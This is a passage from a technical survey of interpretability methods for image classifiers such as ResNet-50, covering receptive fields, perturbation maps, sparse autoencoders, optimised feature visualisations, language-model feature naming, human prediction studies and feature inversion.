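Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM with a more elaborate weighting, and the last row uses the same product as HiResCAM. Gaussian upsampling helped enormously in the last row and slightly for Grad-CAM, but did not help Grad-CAM++. Kim and colleagues attribute this to smoothing, since Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ already average gradients over the grid and the Gaussian smooths them a second time. They may be right, but then the test can't separate the benefit of locating the pixels correctly from the benefit of blur. Ragged edges in a mask could lower the network's confidence on their own.

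Gaussian upsampling assumes that every cell has the same symmetric receptive field in every image, but it does make the loss of detail visible. Two equal Gaussians merge into a single peak unless their centres are more than $2\sigma$ apart. For ResNet-50, $2\sigma$ is about 128 pixels, or four cells in a grid seven cells wide.

A third approach follows active connections backwards from the output. *CNN Fixations* (Mopuri, Garg and Babu, 2017) starts at a class score and keeps the inputs that contributed positively to it. At a convolution, the method multiplies the inputs by the filter's weights and moves to the channel with the largest total. At a max-pooling layer, it moves to the location that supplied the maximum, and where a shortcut rejoins a residual block, it follows whichever branch had the larger value. The trace ends at pixels, which Mopuri and colleagues call fixations.

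The trace could also move to the strongest location within the chosen channel at each convolution. Mopuri and colleagues found that this made little difference to their results, so they kept the location fixed to save computation. With the location fixed, only the pooling layers can move the trace. VGG has five of them, each taking the largest value from separate 2-by-2 blocks, so a trace from the final 7-by-7 grid must end inside the cell's own 32-pixel square. ResNet-50 has a single max-pooling layer, and there the trace can end at most two pixels from the centre of the field in either direction. Using this version therefore means assuming that the evidence lies under the cell, and testing that assumption would require the slower version.

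Mopuri and colleagues evaluated the method by drawing a box around the fixations and comparing it with the labelled object. With ResNet-101, the method's error was 54.3%, compared with 48.3% for CAM and 64.8% for Grad-CAM. But the CAM and Grad-CAM maps should differ only in scale and negative values, as in ResNet-50. They used a different threshold for each method when drawing the boxes, which probably explains much of the 16-point gap between CAM and Grad-CAM. Such scores are weak evidence about where a cell gets its information.

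The most direct approach is to change pixels and see whether the cell changes. This requires no assumption about the shape of the field, although the result depends on what replaces the original pixels. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, apply this approach to the same kind of part-matching network that Carmichael and colleagues studied. They draw the usual box around the most strongly matched part, then search for small changes outside the box that weaken the match as much as possible. If the box contained everything the match depended on, these changes would have no effect. In one of their examples, the match fell by 75%. Because the method selects the most damaging changes, it shows how much the surroundings can matter, which may be far more than they matter in an ordinary photograph.

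### What happens when a cell is silenced

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, use direct perturbation to find the pixels that influence a single cell in ordinary classifiers and face-recognition networks. They alter the photograph step by step until the cell's channel values approach zero. Each step follows the gradient of the sum of those values, scaled so that the most affected pixel changes by one brightness level out of 255. After 500 steps, they take the absolute difference between the altered and original photographs, blur it slightly and rescale it to a maximum of 1.

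In a photograph of a bear, some cells of ResNet-101 gave compact maps on the head or an ear, while others gave maps that stretched across the body and into the background. For face recognition, Zhang and Günther compared residual networks with 34, 50 and 101 layers on a face in profile. In the 34-layer network, the altered pixels stayed close to each cell's own area. In the two deeper networks, cells in the top row of the grid drew on pixels nearer the middle of the face.

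All of these findings about cells come from pictures. Zhang and Günther show maps for every cell in three classifiers and three face-recognition networks, but they don't report what share of the change fell outside a cell's square or how far its centre moved. Their numerical results are for a different use of the method, lowering a class score or the similarity between two faces, so they don't measure how far a cell's information spreads. Removing the 10% of pixels that FAME ranked highest did more damage (a score of 0.43) than removing Grad-CAM's top 10% (0.27), but at 50% Grad-CAM was slightly ahead.

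The spread could easily be measured by adding up the changes outside each cell's square and dividing by the total change. A completely even map would score 98%, because the square covers one forty-ninth of the image. Another possible measure is the distance from the centre of the field to the average position of the changed pixels. This also needs a baseline, because a cell at the top edge can only draw on pixels level with it or below. Even with a perfectly symmetric field, the average position would shift towards the middle of the image, by about 50 pixels for a ResNet-50 cell with a $\sigma$ of 64. This effect may account for some of the shift in the face-recognition pictures, but it can't explain a map whose brightest point has moved to the middle of the face.

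The number of steps may also affect a cell's map. Zhang and Günther found that steps beyond 300 mainly added changes in the background. They use 500 by default, so the map could look wider than if the search had stopped as soon as the cell was silent.

A deeper problem is that the pixels that most easily bring a cell's value to zero may not be the ones that normally activate it. Suppose a cell's value is $\max(0,\ 3a - 5b)$, where $a$ measures how much ear there is in one place and $b$ measures how much of some pattern there is in the background. In the photograph, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the value is 3 and all of it comes from the ear. But the value is more sensitive to $b$, so following the gradient until the value reaches zero lowers $a$ by 0.26 and raises $b$ by 0.44. The resulting map would be brightest in the background, where nothing activated the cell.

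FAME is therefore good evidence that pixels outside the area under a cell can influence it, as the receptive-field arithmetic also shows, but weaker evidence that a cell over the bear's ear normally responds to the bear's body. To test whether it does, one can keep the original photograph in a window around the centre of the cell's receptive field and replace everything outside the window with parts of other photographs. If the cell's values barely change over many replacements, the window contains what drives them. In the example, keeping only the ear would preserve the value of 3 as long as the replacement backgrounds lacked the pattern $b$.

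### How precisely to state a location

An image region that lies outside the full receptive fields of all the cells that matter can't have affected their scores. For ResNet-50, this excludes almost no part of the image, so a statement such as "the background played no part" always requires a test on the image.

The effective field sets the default precision for saying where the evidence is. A reasonable rule is to claim nothing finer than a window $2\sigma$ wide around the centre of the cell's field. For an untruncated Gaussian, that window contains about 47% of the influence, so even this is a lenient standard. Using the measurements by Kim and their co-authors, and a 224-pixel image, it gives:

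| Network | Full field | Window | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 14-by-14 grid | 196 pixels | about 65 pixels | 8% |
| ResNet-50, torchvision | 427 pixels | about 127 pixels | 32% |
| ResNet-101 | 971 pixels | about 121 pixels | 29% |
| ResNet-18 | 435 pixels | about 150 pixels | 45% |

With ResNet-50, an evidence map can thus support a claim about "the upper left of the photograph" but not about "the left ear". A finer claim requires the window test on that photograph. One widens the window until the cell's lead for the predicted class over its rival reaches, say, 90% of its original value under most replacements, and reports that window. If 60 pixels are enough, the location is accurate to 60 pixels for that cell in that image. If the window has to include both the fish and the fingers, narrowing the location to either one requires changing one without the other.

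## Describing what a feature responds to, and testing the description

A narrow window on the photograph may still contain both the fish and the fingers. To tell which one matters, we need to describe what the network responds to in that window and then test the description.

### Channel, direction or contribution

A single channel is the simplest thing to describe. In cell $(i,j)$ of ResNet-50's feature grid, channel $k$ adds $(w_{ck} - w_{dk})\,f_{i,j,k}$ to the lead of class $c$ over class $d$, so one can rank the channels by this product and describe the highest-ranked ones first.

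One channel often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has channels by giving each feature its own combination of channels. Suppose fur activates channel 1, wheels activate channel 2, and printed text activates both. The strongest patches for channel 1 will then be a mixture of fur and text, although looking at both channels distinguishes them. This encoding fails only where fur and a wheel occupy the same spot, which is rare enough to cause few errors.

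A *sparse autoencoder* searches for these combinations. It rewrites the channel values at one location as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained such models on the middle layers of InceptionV1, an older convolutional network:

$$z = \text{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\bigr), \qquad x' = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

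Here $x$ is the vector of channel values, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and the matching entry of $z$ gives its strength. Training makes $x'$ as close to $x$ as possible. Bozoukov used a dictionary 16 times the size of the layer and allowed 32 directions to be active at a time. Bozoukov found directions for animals facing left, animals facing right, and fluffy white dog fur, among others.

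To save computation, Bozoukov trained on only the ten locations in each image with the largest activation vectors, because most locations show background. Shortcuts often lie in the background, so anyone looking for one should sample every location. It also helps to measure the autoencoder's error in units of the class score. If $r = x - x'$ is the part it fails to reconstruct and $d_m$ is column $m$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the lead of $c$ over $d$ in a cell of the feature grid is

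$$s_c - s_d = \text{constant} + \sum_m z_m\,(w_c - w_d)^{\top} d_m + (w_c - w_d)^{\top} r$$

If a cell leads by 10 points and the last term accounts for 6 of them, describing the directions will not explain the prediction, even if the squared error is small.

The best direction for detecting a property can differ from the direction in which that property changes the channel values. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) calls these the decoding and encoding directions. Suppose snow adds 1 to channel 1, while bright light adds 1 to both channels. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 detects snow regardless of the light, so the decoding direction is $(1, -1)$. But snow changes only channel 1, so its encoding direction is $(1, 0)$. If the class score increases with channel 2 and doesn't depend on channel 1, snow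 has no effect on it, but testing snow by moving the features along the decoding direction would still lower the score.

Doumanoglou and colleagues learn the directions in pairs. They use the decoding direction to measure how much of the property each location contains and the encoding direction to calculate the property's effect on the class, then multiply the two results to map the property's contribution. An autoencoder also has both kinds of direction, in its encoder and decoder. Bozoukov made the two identical to reduce the number of directions that never become active. This makes training easier but rules out cases like the snow.

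A third option is to describe patterns of contribution to the output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) introduced CODEC, a method that does this. A channel can be very active without affecting the prediction, so CODEC starts from each channel's estimated effect on the highest logit. In the last layer of ResNet-50, this is the channel's mean multiplied by its weight. For earlier layers, CODEC uses Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients over a series of steps. Melander and colleagues sum each channel's contributions over all locations in each of 50,000 images, then train a sparse autoencoder on the positive totals. The resulting *modes* are groups of channels that tend to raise the output together.

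In a middle layer of ResNet-50, two of the modes most closely associated with "violin" picked out features such as shiny wood and hands. The response to hands suggests that modes may reveal when a network relies on something other than the object itself, such as anglers' fingers in photos of fish. To test whether modes matter to the network, Melander and colleagues switched channels off. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes most relevant to the black widow spider, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across all 1,000 classes, modes built from contributions identified the necessary channels more reliably than modes built from activations.

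This is good evidence that the modes affect the output, but not that "hands" is the right name for one of them. CODEC targets a single logit by default, but it can use any single number computed from the outputs, such as the predicted class's logit minus its rival's. One should also keep the negative contributions, which Melander and colleagues left out of their modes, because evidence against the rival may have decided the prediction.

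### The patches that activate a feature most

The oldest kind of description is a gallery of image crops. To make one, researchers run a large collection of images through the network, find where the feature is strongest in each, and crop around the nine or so strongest locations, taking at most one per image. A 32-pixel square crop at the position of a ResNet-50 cell would leave out most of the pixels that influenced the cell, but a crop wide enough to include them would also show a lot that had no effect.

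Galleries cannot separate things that always appear together. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, its strongest patches will show dogs' faces, and adding more patches of the same kind will not help. The strongest patches can also leave out things the feature responds to less strongly. If fur activates channel 1 at 10 and text activates it at only 6, all nine patches may show fur. Bozoukov therefore looked at images from several levels of activation, which takes little extra effort.

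Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, found a channel for which the nine patches that activated it most strongly seemed to have little in common. The channel responded to the grass behind the objects. People tend to look at the objects in a photograph, so a gallery of patches is especially easy to misread when the feature is in the background.

### Projecting activity back to pixels

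Zeiler and Fergus found the grass with a *deconvolutional network*, which runs the original network's operations in reverse. It starts from one activation, with all others in the layer set to zero, and repeats three steps until it reaches the pixels:

1. Unpooling puts each value back where the maximum was. The forward pass has to record these locations, called switches, because max pooling discards them.
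2. Rectification sets negative values to zero.
3. Filtering applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

The projection looks like a faint piece of the original photograph that emphasises the structures responsible for the activation. To check this, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across three photographs and recorded the total activity of the strongest channel. The activity fell sharply when the square covered the structure in the projection.

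The same experiment showed why a channel's activity is a poor measure of its importance. In a photograph of a car, the most active channel responded to the text on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel, so even a perfect description of that channel would have explained little about the prediction.

The method is less useful for ResNet-50. The photograph affects the projection only through the strength of the starting activation and the switches, and ResNet-50 has just one max-pooling layer, near the input. The projection from a given channel and cell down to that layer would therefore have the same pattern for every photograph. It would show what the filters can respond to, but very little about what they responded to in a particular photograph.

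### Optimised images

An optimised image needs no photographs to start from. One begins with random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the activation $a(x)$ of the chosen feature. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the basic update, in which $\eta$ is the step size:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

The search usually stops at a local maximum, so different starting images can give different results. For a direction $v$, *Probing the Probes* (2025) maximises the similarity between the layer's activations and $v$, instead of maximising a channel's value.

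Left to itself, the search produces noisy patterns that activate the feature strongly but mean nothing to a person. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for unnatural images. *SALVE* (2025), which visualises directions found by a sparse autoencoder, uses two penalties:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x\ \bigl[\,a(x) - \lambda_1 \lVert x\rVert_2^2 - \lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(x)\,\bigr]$$

The first discourages extreme pixel values, and the total variation, $\mathrm{TV}(x)$, discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. *SALVE* also randomly transforms the image during the search, so that the pattern must still activate the feature after small changes.

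Another approach adjusts the image's frequencies instead of its pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's widely used 2017 method favours low frequencies, which form broad shapes rather than fine grain. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) found that this method still produces high frequencies when applied to large modern networks. The paper's own method, MACO, fixes each magnitude at its average across natural photographs and adjusts only the phases.

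Every one of these constraints can leave its own mark on the picture:

| Constraint | What it requires | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation penalty | Smooth changes between neighbouring pixels | Hides fine texture and sharp edges |
| Random shifts, crops or rotations | A pattern that survives small changes | Hides responses that depend on exact position or size |
| Boosted low frequencies | Broad shapes | Makes a texture detector look like a shape detector |
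| Fixed magnitudes (MACO) | The average frequency content of photographs | Hides responses to unusual frequency content |
| A trained image generator | An image the generator can produce | Adds realistic details the feature ignores |

*Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder at each location of a convolutional network trained on images of cells, then makes optimised images with a penalty chosen to produce dark backgrounds. The penalty is reasonable for such images, but it means that a dark background in the result is not evidence that the feature ignores the background.

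Natural appearance also trades off against activation. In a test on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, removing MACO's random crops and noise raised the logit it reached from about 5 to 12 but made the images look less natural. Fel and colleagues point out that a spurious feature may only be visible in an image that departs from natural statistics. Someone looking for a fault may therefore prefer a less natural image.

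Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, stop maximising the activation altogether. They choose real reference images, either photographs of a class or the patches that activate a channel most, and adjust the synthetic image until the distribution of values in each channel matches theirs. On ResNet-50, they compared class images from three methods. They first asked ResNet-50 itself to classify the images, then used CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions:

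| Method | ResNet-50 gives the intended class | CLIP gives the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Olah's method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | (not tested) | 69.1% |

The low figures in the first column are surprising because those two methods are designed to maximise the logit that should be highest. Görgün and colleagues suggest that the images also contain features that raise other logits. VITAL's score in that column is less impressive than it looks, because VITAL copies the internal statistics of real photographs of the class. The CLIP score is better evidence that the images are recognisable.

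But copying real images has the same weakness as using galleries. If most photographs of tench include fingers, VITAL's pictures may include fingers whether or not the network uses them. Görgün and colleagues recognised that inner channels have this problem too, since grass might appear alongside a bird's beak. They therefore weight each activation by its relevance to the chosen channel. They compute relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. In one example, a channel that responded to ears used input from earlier channels that were active on both the ears and the background, and LRP assigned relevance only to the ears. Separating an ear from its background in the picture therefore depends on LRP dividing the score correctly.

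Image generators produce the most realistic pictures, but these are also the hardest to interpret. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes the image generator Stable Diffusion produce pictures that activate the chosen channels. The prompt also serves as a description in words. However, a prompt that produces an eye will usually produce a face around it, and the picture doesn't show which part activated the channel. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds that passing an image through a prompt loses information, and that the loss is worse for units inside the network, sometimes making the method ineffective. It also warns that hand-made penalties can introduce biases, and proposes a method that uses neither prompts nor such penalties.

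### Naming a feature with a language model

Describing a gallery by hand takes time, so researchers have begun to use language models. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger et al., 2025) does this for VGG-16. It uses concept relevance propagation, a version of LRP that follows individual channels, to find the five channels most relevant to a prediction. For each channel, it collects images in which the channel was highly relevant, with heatmaps showing where. GPT-4o names the pattern the images share. It then receives the original photograph, the predicted class and a heatmap of the channel, and explains how the pattern relates to the prediction. A last step combines the five explanations into a summary.

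For a photograph of a lizard that VGG-16 classified as an American chameleon, the five names included "lizards", "elongated green leaves or stems" and "circular holes or openings". The model matched the last one to the lizard's eye. The leaves could be a useful warning that the network relies on habitat. In the summary, the "lizards" channel has 40.6% of the influence and the leaves channel has 21.3%, but the five percentages add up to 100%, so they must be shares of the five chosen channels, not of all the evidence.

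Keeping the naming separate from the photograph is sensible because it prevents the model from choosing a name to suit the prediction. The next step, in which the model explains the highlighted region, is riskier. The model had named one channel "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns", and in a photograph of a cheeseburger, the heatmap highlighted French fries. The model explained that fries resemble sticks and often come with cheeseburgers. That may well be right, but we would also expect such a mismatch if the name were wrong.

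The instructions make such errors hard to notice. If the named pattern is missing from the region, the model has to consider whether the two often occur together. Under this rule, a channel named "sand" that responds to grass under a camel should count as a learned association between camels and sand, but it could just as easily be a misnamed channel for flat, open ground. If there is no connection, the instructions treat the channel as irrelevant to the prediction, even though the relevance scores selected it. It would be safer to test the name again after every mismatch.

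Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to judge the explanations for eight images. The volunteers agreed 78% of the time that the name described a pattern in the example images, but only 61% of the time that the description identified the highlighted part of the original photograph. Agreement on the highlighted part was 85% for the most relevant channel and between 52% and 58% for the other four. The volunteers saw the same pictures as the model and did not have to predict what a channel would do on a new image, so their answers measure whether the text seemed reasonable.

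### Can people predict what a channel will do?

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict how covering part of an image would affect a channel's response. They reasoned that anyone who knows what causes the response should be able to do this.

They chose channels from nine layers of InceptionV1 and measured each channel's activation as its average over all locations. For each channel, they took a natural photograph that activated it strongly and slid a 90-pixel square over it, filled with the average colour of the pixels underneath. They kept two versions of the photograph, one with the square where it lowered the activation most and one where the activation stayed highest. Participants saw nine reference images for the channel and had to choose the version that activated it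 more, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

Fifty online participants did the task in each of five conditions, with 18 main trials per person. The references were:

- optimised images made with Olah's method
- the natural images that activated the channel most
- a mixture of five natural and four optimised images
- natural images blurred everywhere except in the most important patch
- no references at all

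Zimmermann and colleagues checked that participants understood the task and made an effort. Participants who saw references had to get every trial right in a block of four practice trials before continuing. The researchers also excluded anyone who failed hidden checks, such as questions with obvious answers.

Accuracy was about 67% with optimised images, 66% to 67% with the other kinds of reference, and 60% with none. If people who don't know the answer guess and are right half the time, they knew it in about 34% of trials with optimised images and 20% without references. All the references helped, but the experiment found no advantage for optimised images over ordinary photographs. The margins of error were three to five percentage points, so a small advantage is still possible.

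The 60% baseline shows that people can do better than chance without knowing anything about the channel, because important things in photographs tend to stand out. Always choosing the version in which the main object was less covered gave 63%, and so did always choosing the one whose covered area had less contrast. Similar tests need a baseline too, because the 67% alone would overstate how much the descriptions helped by including what people can guess from the photograph.

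Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the result. Two of the researchers took the test and did only one to six percentage points better than the participants. Some channels were much easier than others. People did well on one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but chose the wrong image more than half the time on another. They tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the channel.

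The test can't show whether optimised images separate eyes from faces, because a 90-pixel square covers 16% of a 224-pixel image, enough to hide a dog's eyes along with much of its face. The optimised images may have contained finer information that the task never required. But the argument for them was that they isolate causes better than photographs do, and any such advantage should have been easy for people to use with large squares placed for maximum contrast.

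Later experiments had mixed results. Fel and colleagues repeated the task with 174 people and three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. MACO's images significantly improved performance compared with having no reference images, but Olah's did not. They tested only output-layer units, which each represent a whole class, so a recognisable picture of the class may have been enough to do the task. An inner channel that responds to a texture with no name is a harder case.

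*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine vision models. Participants chose between two images, one that activated the unit strongly and one that activated it weakly. Larger models and datasets did not make the units easier to understand. In a study by Görgün and colleagues, 58 people rated how well synthetic images matched a class name or a channel's strongest patches, and wrote their own labels for some. VITAL did much better than MACO on these tasks, which measure how recognisable the images are. The comparison with the strongest patches favours VITAL because it uses such patches as references.

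### Do optimised images take the same path as photographs?

An optimised image could activate the right unit through a pattern of activity in earlier layers that no photograph produces. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) devised a check for this and applied it to Olah's images for the output units of InceptionV1. They chose output units because the meaning of these units is known. An optimised image for "cat" should activate roughly the same channels in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

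For each layer they computed the rank correlation $\rho$ between the activations of two images, then averaged over many pairs. To make layers comparable, they rescaled the result between two benchmarks:

$$q = \frac{\rho_{\text{optimised, same class}} - \rho_{\text{photos, different classes}}}{\rho_{\text{photos, same class}} - \rho_{\text{photos, different classes}}}$$

$q$ is 1 when the optimised image resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 when it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane resembles one of a cat.

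$q$ was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The low values are easy to excuse in early layers, because a good drawing of a cat can have unusual edges and colours. They are harder to excuse in middle layers, where channels respond to textures and parts of objects. Even the rise in the last third is weak support, since two images can produce similar activations in a late layer when their activations in earlier layers differ.

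The rescaled score $q$ becomes unstable when photographs of the same class are hardly more alike than photographs of different classes, because the denominator is then small. For example, if the benchmark correlations are 0.30 for different classes and 0.32 for the same class, an optimised image at 0.31 would get a $q$ of 0.5, and one at 0.30 would get 0. Anyone who repeats the check should report the raw correlations too.

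In *VITAL*, Görgün and colleagues plotted ResNet-50's last-layer features for five dog breeds in two dimensions. Photographs formed five clusters, while the images made with Olah's method fell on a single point away from all of them. VITAL's images landed in the middle of the correct clusters. Such plots distort distances, but the contrast is large. VITAL should also do well on the path check, because it directly matches activations in several layers. A fair check would use layers left out of the matching.

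Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can change its optimised images while leaving its behaviour on photographs almost unchanged, so an auditor should not rely on such images to examine a network that someone else supplied.

### What the highest and lowest points reveal

Even perfect optimised images would only show where a feature's value is highest and lowest. Geirhos and colleagues asked what a user could predict about its value on other images. Their hypothetical user knows the images $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ that give the lowest and highest values of a function $f$, along with the values $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, and has to estimate $f(x)$ for any other image.

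Without further knowledge, the user can answer with the midpoint, $(f_{\min} + f_{\max})/2$, which is off by at most half the range. By the theorem, no method of reading the images can guarantee a smaller error. For any function in certain large families, another function in the same family has the same highest and lowest points but differs so much that any estimate is off by at least half the range for one of the two. The families include neural networks, networks trained in the usual way on data, and functions that only increase.

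Knowing that the function is a simple weighted sum doesn't help either, as long as it has more than one input. Suppose a channel's value is

$$f = a\,e + (1-a)\,h$$

where $e$ is how much of a dog's eyes is visible and $h$ how much of the rest of its face, both from 0 to 1. For any $a$ strictly between 0 and 1, the value is highest when everything is visible and lowest when nothing is. The best optimised image is therefore a complete face whether $a$ is 0.9, which makes the channel mainly an eye detector, or 0.1, which makes it mainly a face detector. The difference only appears when the eyes are shown without the face, where the value is 0.9 in one case and 0.1 in the other.

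Among the function families studied, a user can reliably predict exact values only for constant functions and weighted sums of a single input. If the user knows that $f$ changes slowly enough from one image to another, they can also tell whether its value on a new image is closer to its highest or lowest value.

The theorem is about guarantees over all possible images, including ones no camera would produce, so it doesn't show that optimised images are useless in practice. It also assumes that the user sees only the extremes, whereas a user who also knows how the channel responds to a few hundred ordinary photographs has much more information. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images for exploration but not for confirmation, and always with other methods. In a spatial check, an optimised image can therefore suggest "fingers" as a hypothesis but can't count as evidence for it.

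### Putting a written description to the test

Once a feature has a description in words, one can test it without human participants. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) starts from the share of people who correctly pick which of two images activates a unit strongly, and moves on to automated versions of the test. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) generates a set of images from each candidate label with a text-to-image model and measures the unit's average response, $a(k)$, to label $k$. The score of a label is

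$$\phi(k) = \frac{a(k) - \min_t a(t)}{\max_t a(t) - \min_t a(t)}$$

where $t$ runs over all the candidate labels. The test images fit the label whether or not they activate the unit, as they should, but the best candidate always scores 1, however bad it is. Suppose a channel reaches 9 on its strongest natural patches, and the labels "ski pants", "curtain" and "sail" produce average responses of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. "Ski pants" gets a perfect score although the channel barely responds to ski pants. One should therefore report the raw responses as well and compare them with the channel's values on natural images.

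Other scores have different weaknesses, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on which to use and often choose one without theoretical justification. The result also depends on the test images, so *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) resamples them many times and repeats the naming each time. This gives a set of possible concepts with a stated probability of including the true one. If "ski pants", "snow" and "folded fabric" all remain in the set, the description should include all three. Resampling can't add a concept that was missing from the candidates, though, or distinguish between two that occur together in every image.

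To separate properties that occur together, one has to find or make images that contain one without the other. For eyes and faces, the test uses four kinds of image: faces with eyes, faces with the eyes painted over, eyes on a plain background, and backgrounds alone. If a channel's average activations on them are 10, 2, 8 and 0, it responds mainly to eyes. If they are 10, 1, 1 and 0, it responds strongly only to the two together, and neither "eyes" nor "face" is an adequate name. A channel named "fingers" can be tested the same way, with hands that hold no fish and fish that nobody is holding. Objects should stay as close as possible to their original size and position, because a channel that responds to fingers around a fish may not respond to a hand that fills the frame.

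## Reconstructing an image from the feature grid

Testing descriptions one at a time covers only the features that someone thought to describe. Inversion starts from the whole feature grid of the disputed photograph and produces an image to match it. If the grid of a tench photograph yields a picture with fingers around the fish, the grid may contain information about fingers, and nobody had to guess which of the 2,048 channels to examine. The hard part is telling which details came from the grid and which came from the inversion method.

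### Searching for a matching image

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, treated inversion as a search that works like the one for an optimised image, except that it tries to match a whole set of feature values instead of maximising one. If $g$ is the network up to the chosen layer, $x$ the photograph and $x'$ the candidate image, the search minimises

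$$\frac{\lVert g(x') - g(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert g(x)\rVert^2} + \lambda_1 \sum_{p} |x'_p|^6 + \lambda_2 \sum_{u,v}\Bigl[(x'_{u+1,v}-x'_{u,v})^2 + (x'_{u,v+1}-x'_{u,v})^2\Bigr]^{\beta/2}$$

The fraction is the feature distance. The other two terms form an *image prior*, which favors images that look natural. The sixth-power term penalizes extreme pixel values, and the last term is a total variation penalty. With $\beta = 1$, the reconstructions had isolated bright spikes. Raising $\beta$ to 2 removed the spikes but softened the edges.

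Mahendran and Vedaldi applied this to AlexNet, an early convolutional network with eight layers of weights. For the output of its last pooling layer, the reconstruction's features differed from the original's by 19% of the average distance between the features of two photographs. Making the total variation penalty a hundred times weaker reduced this to 16.6%. For the deepest layers, however, a much weaker penalty gave images that matched the features very well but hardly looked like photographs, so the image that best matches the features is not the one people find easiest to recognise.

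Running the search several times from different noise gives different pictures, which show what the features don't determine. For a photograph of a flamingo, reconstructions from the deepest layers contained several copies of the bird or its parts at different positions and sizes. For this reason, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) argues that an inversion should be judged by its features and not by its likeness to the photograph. An image that looks different but has the same features is a success, because it reveals a change that doesn't affect those features.

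The search can also use only part of the features. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed an image from the central 5-by-5 locations of each layer, the prior left the irrelevant parts of the picture blank. In some layers, the reconstructed part was much smaller than the full receptive field. For ResNet-50, one could reconstruct from just the few cells where the predicted class leads its rival by the most, which would give a rough idea of what those cells contain.

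### Decoders that return an average

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network, a *decoder*, to turn features back into images. Training minimised the squared difference between each photograph's pixels and the decoder's output. The best possible decoder for this objective returns the average of all natural images that share the given features:

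$$\hat{x}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,x \mid g(x) = \phi\,]$$

Suppose half the photographs with a certain feature grid show a red ball and the other half show the same ball in green. The decoder will average them and produce an olive ball. The reconstruction is sharp where the photographs agree and blurred where they differ, so the blur roughly shows what the features leave undetermined. However, the reconstruction may not have the same features as the photographs, because none of them contains an olive ball and the network might respond to one quite differently.

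Even a decoder of this kind learns a prior from its training images. Dosovitskiy and Brox demonstrated this with HOG, an older hand-designed description of edge directions, which they computed from greyscale images. These features contain no colour, but the decoder usually coloured grass green and sky blue. It sometimes got colours wrong, and the wrong colours looked as definite as the right ones.

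For AlexNet's deeper layers, reconstructions from Mahendran and Vedaldi's search lost the original colours and positions, but the trained decoder recovered both, even from the final class scores. The features therefore still contained this information, so a detail missing from a reconstruction may still be in the grid.

### Adding a mask

Neither method points to a region. Du, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion*, changed the search so that it does. They build the candidate image by blending the photograph with a background $b$, usually a blurred copy of the photograph, according to a mask $m$ with values from 0 to 1:

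$$x' = m \odot x + (1-m)\odot b$$

The method then finds the smallest mask that preserves the features, by minimising the feature distance plus a penalty on the mask's size. Choosing the mask's value freely at every pixel tended to produce scattered specks, so Du and colleagues make the mask a weighted sum of the channels in a late convolutional layer, enlarged to the size of the image. For VGG-19, this means finding 512 weights.

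A mask from this stage is not specific to any class. In a photograph with an elephant and a zebra, it covered both animals, because both are needed to reproduce the features. A further stage therefore adjusts the weights so that the probability of a chosen class is high when only the masked region is kept and low when that region is blurred. VGG-19 gave the photograph a probability of 95.3% for "African elephant" and 0.2% for "zebra", and the method found the right animal for each class.

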